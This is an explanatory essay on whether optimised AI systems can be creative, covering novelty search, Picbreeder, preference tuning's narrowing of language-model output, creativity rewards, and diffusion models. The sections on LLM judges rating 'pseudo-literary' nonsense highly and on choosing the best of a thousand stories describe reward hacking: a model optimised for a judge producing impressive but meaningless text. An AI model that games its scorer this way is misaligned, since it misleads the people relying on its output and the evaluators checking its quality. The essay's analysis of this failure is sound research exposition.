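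The last row of the table is the least favourable to novelty search. With the outer walls removed, a robot could keep scoring for novelty indefinitely by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction each time. Unlike compression progress, the novelty score does not measure whether the program is learning anything. Most creative domains are more like the open maze than the closed one, since there are endless new ways to arrange words or paint that nobody would care about.

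The results also depended on how Lehman and Stanley described behaviour. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze could count as behaving the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Stopping position was a good description partly because the task was to reach a position. In choosing it, the designers used their knowledge of what kind of goal it was, although the program had no information about where the goal was.

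### Setting a skull as the target

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures much as in Karl Sims's graphics program, choosing from 15 images at a time. Users could publish their pictures for other people to continue. A small neural network, evolved with NEAT, produced each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its brightness or colour. Users found thousands of interesting images, including a butterfly, an apple and a skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

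Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could find six of these pictures again when given them as targets. They replaced the human user with a formula that scored how closely each candidate matched the target, pixel by pixel. They ran the program 20 times for each picture, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

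| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful | Connections in original network | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

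Woolley and Stanley tested whether the formula was bad at comparing pictures. They gave the program the right network structure for the simple pattern, which left it only five connection weights to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate formula would have made the results worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower.

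This is persuasive about resemblance, but the comparison with Picbreeder isn't quite fair, because Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after users had found it. Last week's lottery winner would almost certainly fail if she tried to win again, but trying wouldn't be the cause. Woolley and Stanley concede that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, so Picbreeder isn't a way to get a skull on request either. They answer that the site's real achievement was a steady supply of interesting pictures, of which the skull was just one. But the experiment introduced a target and removed the people at the same time.

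The lottery objection doesn't explain why the successful runs ended with such large networks. Woolley and Stanley argue that a target rewards small local improvements, so the program adds a bit of structure for each bit of the picture and never finds the overall pattern. Some of the extra size may come from the length of the runs, since NEAT adds structure as it goes and these runs usually lasted hundreds or thousands of generations.

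### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined the internal workings of two networks that draw the skull. Picbreeder's users had bred the first. To make the second, the researchers rearranged the bred network into regular layers without changing what it computes, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The two networks drew effectively identical pictures.

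Because these networks take only a position as input, the researchers could draw each neuron's response across the whole image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and distinct neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides didn't become symmetrical until the output layer, and the earlier layers contained a patchwork of patterns, many of which looked little like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one concept, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with features they shouldn't affect.

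The bred network is a better starting point for new pictures. Changing a single weight in it could widen the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network just distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images. They think the order in which features are discovered matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between generations 20 and 36, before anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it.

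Three images are enough to show that networks can produce identical pictures and still differ greatly in what they produce after a small change. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates this in causal terms, saying that two representations can match on everything we observe yet differ once we intervene. But the images can't show that having a fixed target caused the difference. The trained network had only one finished picture to learn from, and nothing in it indicates that mouths can open, whereas the bred network came from 74 generations of people choosing what they liked. As future work, Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether its internal structure becomes more orderly.

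They also say that nobody yet understands how much NEAT's use of small starting networks contributed. Woolley and Stanley's experiment helps a little, because their program also used NEAT and still produced bloated networks when it had a target.

Extending the argument from skulls to language models is a much bigger step. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers three times out of three but got the total of chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate methods for adding different things. GPT-4 gets both sums right, which they acknowledge could mean either that it has found one general method or that its methods are still fractured but cover more cases. We can't tell which from correct answers alone, just as we couldn't tell from the finished skull how either network had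 drawn it.

### Artists who want to make something good

Stanley and Lehman describe how Elvis Presley's signature sound came from playing around in the studio, and conclude that having no objective can lead to the greatest discoveries. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, replies that Presley and his band did have an objective, which was to record a good song.

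Hertzmann's other examples include the Beatles, who in January 1969 had a few weeks to write and record an album. Paul McCartney improvised on his guitar until the beginnings of "Get Back" emerged. At one point the band considered making it a protest song about anti-immigration policies. If they had released that version, listeners would surely have assumed that the political message came first, although the chorus did. Hertzmann argues that the band wanted a good song throughout, while their more specific intentions changed. McGregor, Mora McGinity and Griffiths, in *How Many Robots Does It Take?*, similarly suggest that an artist's goal changes and may not exist until the work is under way.

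"Make a good song" is a vague objective that would fit almost anything the band ended up recording, but it gave them a reason to keep some of what they improvised and drop the rest. Silver's adhesive also needed somebody with a use for it. Picbreeder fits Hertzmann's account rather well too. Woolley and Stanley claim only that the site as a whole had no unified goal. Individual users still selected pictures that appealed to them in every generation on the way to the skull.

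Hertzmann proposes giving painting programs what he calls underspecified problems, in which the program's search includes the style and specific aims of a painting. A model that approximates human judgements of art would score the results. The designer would not have to specify the painting but would still have to specify this model, which would be another proxy. Hertzmann sketches this approach but does not build it.

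Novelty search also has an objective. Lehman and Stanley write that it explicitly maximises novelty, using a measure that the designer has to fit to the domain. Hertzmann adds that, for finding paths, it is essentially a variant of RRT, a classic goal-directed algorithm. Stanley and Lehman consider open-ended search different from optimisation because its objective keeps changing. The archive does make novelty search unusual, since a behaviour that scores well at first will score badly once the program has produced it a few times. But even though the measure changes, the program still keeps whatever scores highest on it.

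### Keeping the best of each kind

It makes sense to combine closeness to the goal with novelty, because a search for closeness alone can get stuck in dead ends and a search for novelty alone can drift into areas with nothing useful. Lehman and Stanley report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009, searching for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with closeness found more exact ones. Methods that look for a varied collection of good solutions are now called quality-diversity methods.

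One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses a few features in which solutions can differ and uses them to divide the possibilities into cells. The program stores the best candidate found so far for each cell. On each round it picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, and works out which cell the altered version belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the program stores the new version there.

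The melody program could use eight cells, one for each number of different notes a tune can have. Suppose the cell for three different notes contains C D D E E D C C, using the lower C throughout. No step is larger than two semitones and the tune ends on its home note, so it scores ten. Changing the first E to an A gives C D D A E D C C, which has two large leaps and scores only eight. The original program would discard this melody. MAP-Elites compares it only with other melodies that have four different notes, so the program can keep it and build on it if that cell is empty or holds a melody scoring seven or less.

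This resembles what happened on Picbreeder, where a user whose picture of an egg mutated into a teapot could start breeding teapots instead. Kumar and colleagues say that MAP-Elites captures such detours well. They also wrote in 2025 that there was no definitive way to pair an open-ended process with the gradient descent used to train large models.

MAP-Elites still needs someone to supply a scorer and decide which differences matter. With the original scorer, the home note played eight times in a row would always remain the best melody that uses only one note. Very large spaces also remain a problem. Dividing two features into ten bands each gives 100 cells, but dividing ten features this way gives ten billion, most of which would stay empty. The method works best when people already have a rough idea of the ways in which good solutions differ.

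### Which objectives obstruct

In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley kept their goal and changed only the objective. They still wanted a robot that reached the exit, checked whether each robot had, and stopped when one did, but they no longer rewarded robots for getting closer. Yet their paper ends by advising that to achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them.

Fixed and specific objectives can obstruct discovery, but not all objectives do, since the searches that did well also had a measure of what to keep, whether a novelty score or a user's taste. Rewarding resemblance to a target works badly when the steps leading to it don't resemble it. Not every problem is like that, as the medium maze shows, and Lehman and Stanley themselves warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better in general. A designer can rarely tell in advance which kind of problem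 she has, because she would need to know the stepping stones already, so she has a good practical reason to keep a variety of candidates.

But creative work seldom has a target as specific as the skull. Woolley and Stanley could score images by their resemblance to the skull only because someone had already found it, and a composer can't score drafts by their distance from a song that doesn't exist yet. An engineer who wants original work from a machine therefore has to reward something more general, such as novelty or people's approval. The maze and skull experiments give little indication of what happens when a program optimises strongly for approval.

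## What happens when models are rewarded for seeming creative?

Developers optimise chatbots for approval. They start with a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes the usual next step as a shorter period of training that rewards the model for output that people like or that has other desired properties, such as correctness. This preference tuning makes the model far more useful, because a base model may respond to a question by adding more questions. It also changes what the model writes when there is no right answer, as when a user asks for a poem.

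### From ratings to a tuned model

Developers can't have a person rate every text a model produces during training, so they train a reward model to predict the ratings. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

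Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

The developer then tunes the language model to write text with a high score. With nothing to hold it back, the model would end up producing whichever response scores highest, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from the known solution for the best balance between reward and penalty:

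tuned(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here base(y) is the probability that the original model writes response y, tuned(y) is the probability after tuning, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

Suppose a base model is asked for a story about a lighthouse. It writes about a lonely keeper half the time and about a moth the other half. The stories are equally good, but people choose the keeper story in 55% of comparisons. By the first formula, its score must be about 0.2 higher than the moth story's. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of getting the keeper story by exp(0.2/0.1), which is about 7.4, so the model now writes it 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, the figure is 98%.

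In this example, the moth nearly disappeared even though the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly and the penalty worked as intended. This happened because the objective was to write what scores highest, and a slight preference is enough to determine what scores highest.

### Evidence that tuning narrows output

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The tuned versions chose 7 far too often, and on a standard measure their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

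The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to each model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest hiding place. A perfectly unpredictable player would escape about 85% of the time. The larger base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, and its tuned versions in 31.0% to 53.1%.

West and Potts also tested poetry, a more creative task than picking numbers or hiding places. The base model and two tuned versions wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People compared pairs of poems 720 times, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but the most pleasant on none, and preferred it overall on only one. In its coffee poem, adenosine dances through the poet's receptors, while one tuned model's coffee poem begins "Rich aroma fills the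 air".

Four topics is a small sample, but if each model had been equally likely to win, the base model would have had only a 1 in 81 chance of winning on originality in all four. More importantly, preference across the poems had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. The raters could evidently recognise originality, but it had almost no bearing on which poem they preferred, so a reward model trained on such preferences would learn to reward pleasantness.

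Zhang and colleagues studied when the variety disappears during training, using Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each stage. They measured how much poems written from the same prompt differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after preference tuning. More than half of the variety was therefore lost before preference tuning, which roughly halved what was left. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) follows fiction through similar stages in one model family, and describes the overall effect as a compression of theme, emotion and style.

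For example, Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" and printed three of the results. In all three, a character named Elara vanished and her side of the bed was cold.

### How alike are different models?

Users can avoid one model's habits by switching to another model only if the second model doesn't share them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models. They used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform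 Yourself."

Two answers to the same question are bound to resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do, so the similarity of about 0.1 that Jiang and colleagues report for unrelated prompts is a weak baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a tougher comparison by pairing answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were also above 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas, compared with the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues had reported for same-prompt answers under one setting. So there is an effect, but it is a good deal smaller than it first appeared. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the comparison with unrelated prompts only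 a reference for the scale.

The best-known example in the Hivemind paper is a figure showing 1,250 metaphors about time, with a large cluster comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the second cluster. They had a language model label 2,150 of the original team's responses and found that 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were spread over many rarer metaphors. This corrects the description of the responses but hardly makes the models look more imaginative.

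Neither team knows how often people would choose the river. It has been a common metaphor for time since Heraclitus, and the models may simply reflect that. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people, but they suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions, so they did not use the pilot as a baseline. The Hivemind results also don't show that preference tuning made the models alike. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible explanations.

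### A taste for the familiar

In the lighthouse example, people happened to prefer the keeper. If people had random slight preferences, tuning would still narrow the answers to each prompt, but it would sometimes favour the moth. Zhang and colleagues argue that the preferences are not random. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters should tend to favour typical text. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and write the reward as

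r(y) = r_true(y) + α log base(y)

where r_true(y) is how good the response really is and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which does not affect the result.) They use the base model's probability as a measure of typicality, since the base model has learned what text usually looks like. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

tuned(y) ∝ base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

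If two responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for both, so only the power γ changes their relative frequency. On every prompt, it makes the more common response even more common. For example, if the base model writes them 60% and 40% of the time, the split becomes 69–31 with γ = 2 and 92–8 with γ = 6.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness score. On average, people rated the more typical response as more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

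This is decent evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that they are wrong to do so. A correct answer that is clumsy or rambling will be both less typical and less helpful than a clear one, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing. The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it using the average probability per word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. And because typicality bias acts through people's preferences, it does not explain why Tulu 3 lost variety while imitating example answers.

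Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automated measure. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
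| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several jokes at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) similarly found that on questions with many valid answers, asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt instead. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Still, both studies suggest that tuned models keep much of their variety, and that tuning changes what they write by default more than what they can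 write.

### Putting a creativity score into the training

If rewarding approval makes models predictable, developers could try rewarding creativity. One way is to change direct preference optimisation, a kind of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For creative writing, John Joon Young Chung and colleagues (2025) weighted each pair by a diversity score, which measures how much the preferred response differs from others to the same prompt. A pair whose preferred story scores 0.8 then counts four times as much as one whose preferred story scores 0.2.

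Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended this to four scores. The weight of each pair is

w = λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

where the researchers choose each λ to set how much that score counts. Surprise is how improbable another language model finds the response, and quality is the output of a reward model. Novelty is the difference between how widely the words in a response range in meaning and how widely they range in the other preferred responses. The formula ignores the direction of this difference, so a response whose words are unusually close in meaning counts as novel too.

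The researchers collected more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 creativity tests, each rated for creativity by at least two people. They used 42,058 pairs of these responses to train versions of two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On prompts kept out of the training, each version did best on the score it was trained to raise. Adding the quality score to the training raised quality but lowered the score originally targeted, which fits the trade-off between novelty and quality.

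Human judgements matter more than scores on the formula used to train a model, because a model can improve those scores without becoming more creative. People made 320 comparisons without knowing that the texts came from machines. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o. The version also trained on the quality score did slightly worse. But the comparisons covered only one task, completing sentences, with four prompts.

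Even without the four scores, ordinary preference tuning on the same data did better than the existing models on the automated measures. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from asking raters to judge creativity rather than say which answers they liked better, as is usual for preference data. After training, the models were also more likely to write toxic or unsafe responses, even to prompts that didn't invite them.

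Instead of using a creativity score in this way, *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a tuned model to insert special markers that open passages written more like a base model's. Annotators found its stories more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. The variety also helped outside fiction, since later training on mathematics raised the model's score on a standard test by about 5 percentage points more than the same training did for the ordinary model.

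*PRISM* (2026) lists methods that reward rare outcomes, add a bonus for differences in wording or meaning, or encourage a model to try what it has seldom tried, which resembles novelty search. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trains a model on more creative writing before reinforcement learning (training by reward), on the grounds that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do.

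### A judge that can check the answer

Chess puzzles can be judged more reliably than stories. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) trained a generator on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then rewarded it for new positions that passed a chess engine's tests. Each position had to be legal, differ from earlier ones, and have one counter-intuitive move that was clearly better than the rest.

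*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026), a follow-up study, gives formulas for two of these requirements. If a certain loss is −1 and a certain win is 1, the best move must lead the second-best by more than 0.5. Counter-intuitiveness is

r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

where d is the search depth at which the engine, Stockfish, first finds the best move, and v is the value of any piece the move captures. The score has to be above 0.1. If Stockfish finds a quiet move at depth 10, the score is 0.16 and the position passes. If the move captures a queen, which is worth 9, the score drops to 0.06 and the position fails. This makes sense, because capturing the queen is the first thing most players would consider.

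Reinforcement learning greatly increased the share of counter-intuitive chess positions. Experts judged some of the puzzles to be as creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive as published compositions. However, they saw puzzles selected for a booklet, while the researchers compared the models using a million positions from each. The experiment shows that the method can produce very good puzzles, but it doesn't show that its typical puzzle is as good.

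The tests for a legal position and a single best move closely match what the designer wants, and a strong engine rarely gets them wrong. Depth is a much looser proxy because it measures what is difficult for Stockfish, and a person may overlook a move that the engine finds at once.

### High marks for nonsense

No engine can check a short story, and human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to grade the text. Christoph Heilig, a German researcher, tested how OpenAI's GPT models rate "pseudo-literary" nonsense. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the models consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning features switched on to let them work through an answer first.

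The finding fits critics' earlier suspicion about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They thought its fiction sounded literary but often meant nothing, and that OpenAI had optimised it to write text that other language models rate highly. This is plausible, since a model trained on such judges' scores could score higher by sounding literary than by making sense. But Heilig's ratings show only that the judges have this weakness. They can't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on such judges' scores, and human raters who skim might reward the same habits.

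The weakness also affects the research on remedies. Zhang and colleagues report that asking a model for several responses with their probabilities increases variety without reducing quality, but they used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge quality. Ismayilzada and colleagues used a reward model. These judges may be more reliable than the ones Heilig tested, but any claim that quality did not suffer depends on the judge's reliability.

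### Choosing the best of a thousand stories

A judge that is right nearly all the time can still be a poor target for optimisation. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stands for when someone optimises it hard. The simplest way to optimise is to produce many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one.

Suppose an editor has a model write a batch of stories and publishes the one an automated judge scores highest. The stories' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with an average of zero and the same standard deviation. The second and third columns of the table show what the editor can expect on average.

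Now suppose one story in a thousand is impressive nonsense, with a true quality of 0, and the judge always scores such stories above all others. The last two columns show the effect.

| Stories written | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Chance that nonsense wins | True quality if nonsense is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 1% | 60 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 10% | 61 |
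| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 63% | 27 |

With ordinary scoring errors, choosing from more stories always gets the editor a better one, but the winner's score becomes more misleading. The winner of ten is overrated by 11 points on average, and the winner of a thousand by 23, because a top score is usually partly luck.

When nonsense is rare, a larger batch helps at first and then does great harm. The editor would see only the winning scores, which keep rising. A random sample of a hundred stories would probably contain no nonsense, and the flawed judge would then look exactly as reliable as the judge without the flaw. The editor has to check the winning stories with a different judge.

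Training a model on a judge's scores is also a search for what scores highest, so it carries the same risk. The penalty for moving away from the base model gives some protection. If the base model almost never writes impressive nonsense, tuning has to make such nonsense enormously more likely before it matters, and a large β prevents that. But it also limits how much tuning can improve the stories.

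### Telling a mistake from a difference in taste

The table could list true quality because its numbers were invented. For a real story, somebody has to judge the quality without relying on the score that training raised. This is sometimes possible. If a second engine finds another winning move, the position isn't a proper puzzle, whatever reward it earned. If Heilig builds a passage to be meaningless, a judge that praises its depth is wrong. A reader with three stories about Elara can see that the model is repeating itself, although any one of them might have seemed original. Such checks can measure the gap between seeming creative and being creative, at least for the part of creativity they test.

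In other cases there is no correct answer to check a model's judgement against. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example, and on some the votes split widely. Reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided people, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. Jiang and colleagues see this as a failure to reflect the variety of human taste. But if 13 people prefer one poem and 12 prefer the other, a reward model that ranks the second poem higher is matching the minority's preference rather than mistaking a poem that only seems creative for one that is.

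The poems about coffee are a harder case, because people agreed that the base model's poems were original but mostly preferred others. Someone who cares most about originality will think preference tuning made the models worse poets, while someone who wants a pleasant verse for a café wall will think it made them better. Measurement can't settle their disagreement, because they agree about what the poems are like.

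Even then, an engineer can measure whether a model reflects the disagreement. In the lighthouse example, 45% of readers preferred the story about the moth, but the tuned model wrote about the moth only 12% of the time, or 2% with the weaker penalty. She doesn't have to decide which story is better to see that the model writes about the moth too rarely for those readers.

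## Can an optimised system go beyond what it was trained on?

Preference tuning narrows what a model writes by default, but a developer can tune the model differently. A more basic objection is that no tuning would help, because a system that learns from existing work can only reproduce that work in another form. One researcher claims to have proved a version of this for language models, and others have tested the objection on previously unsolved problems.

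### A ceiling of one quarter

In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, published an argument that language models can never be more creative than an average person. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, explains how it works. Cropley starts from the standard definition and multiplies effectiveness by novelty. He then considers how a language model writes, which is by calculating a probability for each possible next word. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is very probable, so it fits well but surprises nobody. "Red wrench" is surprising but makes no sense. Cropley therefore takes a word's effectiveness, E, to rise with its probability, and its novelty, N, to be whatever is left over:

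C = E × N, with N = 1 − E

C = E(1 − E) = 1/4 − (E − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so C can't be more than 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when E is 1/2. A word with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores 0.09, and so does a word with an effectiveness of 0.1. Cropley matches the maximum of 0.25 to the boundary between amateur and professional work on a scale that psychologists use for levels of creativity. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), where he works, he says that a skilled artist can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM "never will".

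The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E. The roll-out bicycle cover scored more than 0.4 earlier because its novelty and usefulness were rated separately. If novelty is defined as 1 − E, nobody can score above 0.25, including a prize-winning novelist whose words we scored this way. Cropley exempts people because he thinks they can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, but his formula rules that out for any writer, so it can't be what separates people from machines. Varshney derived the shape of his trade-off curve, whereas Cropley assumed a straight line. Dolan lists this as a limitation of the study.

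A second problem is that the formula scores single words, while people judge whole works. Suppose a model writes a sentence of twenty words, each with a probability of one half given the words before it. Every word scores the maximum of 0.25. But the probability of the whole sentence is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If we apply the formula to the whole sentence, its novelty is 0.999999, its effectiveness is 0.000001, and its creativity is practically zero. The two results can't both measure the sentence's creativity correctly. Scoring whole texts this way would also give every long book an effectiveness near zero, because adding words always lowers the probability.

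A text is not creative just because it is improbable, since a shopping list of twenty items is very improbable too. For *Death of the Novel(ty) (2025)*, expert writers closely read passages by people and machines, and judged only 9% of the expressions with the rarest wording to be creative. A text can also be original in ways other than its wording. A detective story, for example, can use only words that are quite predictable in context to reveal that its narrator is the murderer. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation (2025)* describes separate measures for unexpected words, original phrases and unusual sentence structures.

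A model's probabilities reflect what people usually write, which is only a rough guide to what would work. The most damaging assumption is that a probable word is an effective one. The best-known counterexample comes from the board game Go. DeepMind first trained its program AlphaGo to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against itself. In March 2016, in the second game of a match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, by the program's estimate. If human probability measured effectiveness, the move's effectiveness would be only 0.0001. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The European champion Fan Hui called the move beautiful and said that it was not a human move.

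The rules of Go defined AlphaGo's problem, and the final score measured its success. But one win doesn't show how much the 37th move contributed, and a move within the rules is exploratory creativity at most. AlphaGo also isn't a language model. Still, it shows how a system that has learned human habits can find good options that people rarely choose. Such a system needs some way to evaluate those options. Cropley's model doesn't include one, because it assumes that the system either picks probable words or samples them at random.

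Cropley also cites studies in which machine-written stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work. This is better evidence than the formula, and it is consistent with the effect of preference tuning on a model's default style. But averages for particular models and prompts don't show the most a model can do. Alesha Brown, a publisher who thinks that machines lack the motives behind art, told Live Science (*Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*) that her case is "an argument about agency and depth, not an ironclad mathematical proof".

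### An image generator that did its job perfectly

The objection is stronger for diffusion models, a kind of image generator. To train one, engineers add random noise to images until nothing recognisable remains, and train a network to reverse the process. To make a picture, they start with fresh noise and use the network to remove it in small steps. There is a proof that a network that had learned this task perfectly could produce only its training images, and Kamb and Ganguli (2024) explain why in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

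At each step, the best possible guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training images. Leaving out a rescaling step, the weight of image i is

wᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ² is the sum of the squared differences between its pixels and those of the noisy picture, and σ is the amount of noise. Suppose there are two training images of 100 pixels each, one all black (every pixel 0) and one all white (every pixel 1). The noise level is 1, and the pixels of the noisy picture average 0.55, barely lighter than mid-grey. Its squared distance from the black image is then greater than its squared distance from the white one by 10, so the white image gets exp(10/2), or about 148, times as much weight. The next step moves the picture towards white, which gives the white image even more weight. The process ends with an exact copy of the white image.

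Real diffusion models often produce pictures that are far from anything in their training data, so they must be failing to meet their objective. Kamb and Ganguli traced the failure to two features of convolutional networks, a common type for images. Such a network computes the change to each pixel from only a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere. One corner of the picture can therefore come to match part of one training image while another corner matches part of a different one, and these parts can appear in different positions from those they had in the training images. With 3 × 3 patches and the same two training images, the finished picture can be any of a vast number of arrangements in which each pixel matches the majority colour of its patch. One example is a picture that is black on the left and white on the right, since even a pixel along the border has the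 same colour as six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into formulas that predict, pixel by pixel, the picture a trained network will make from a given sample of noise. They measured the fit with r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For the best network on each of four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and faces, the median r² in their summary is between 0.94 and 0.96. Some of the detailed results for individual networks are slightly lower, down to 0.89. The formulas also reproduce some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process each patch is less than about five pixels across, so the network adds a leg in one place without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

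The fit is weaker for networks with attention, a component that lets distant parts of a picture influence one another. On 100 images from one such network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a prediction that the network would copy its training images. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention organises the patchwork into coherent objects, but they don't claim to have a full theory of the many modern generators that use it.

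This result shows that a system trained to match its data can do more than reproduce it. But calling the novelty a failure is slightly misleading. The network fails at its objective of fitting a finite set of training images, but the designer wanted new pictures of the same kind, so a perfect score would have been useless to her. As with the Sussex radio, the objective differs from what the designer wants, though here she benefits when the system scores poorly on it.

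The result also shows that whether a picture goes "beyond the training data" depends on whether we compare whole images or small patches. No training image looks like the finished picture, but every small patch of it closely resembles a patch of some training image. This is a very pure form of combinational creativity. A critic could say that the network has invented nothing, and a defender could reply that a collage artist works in the same way.

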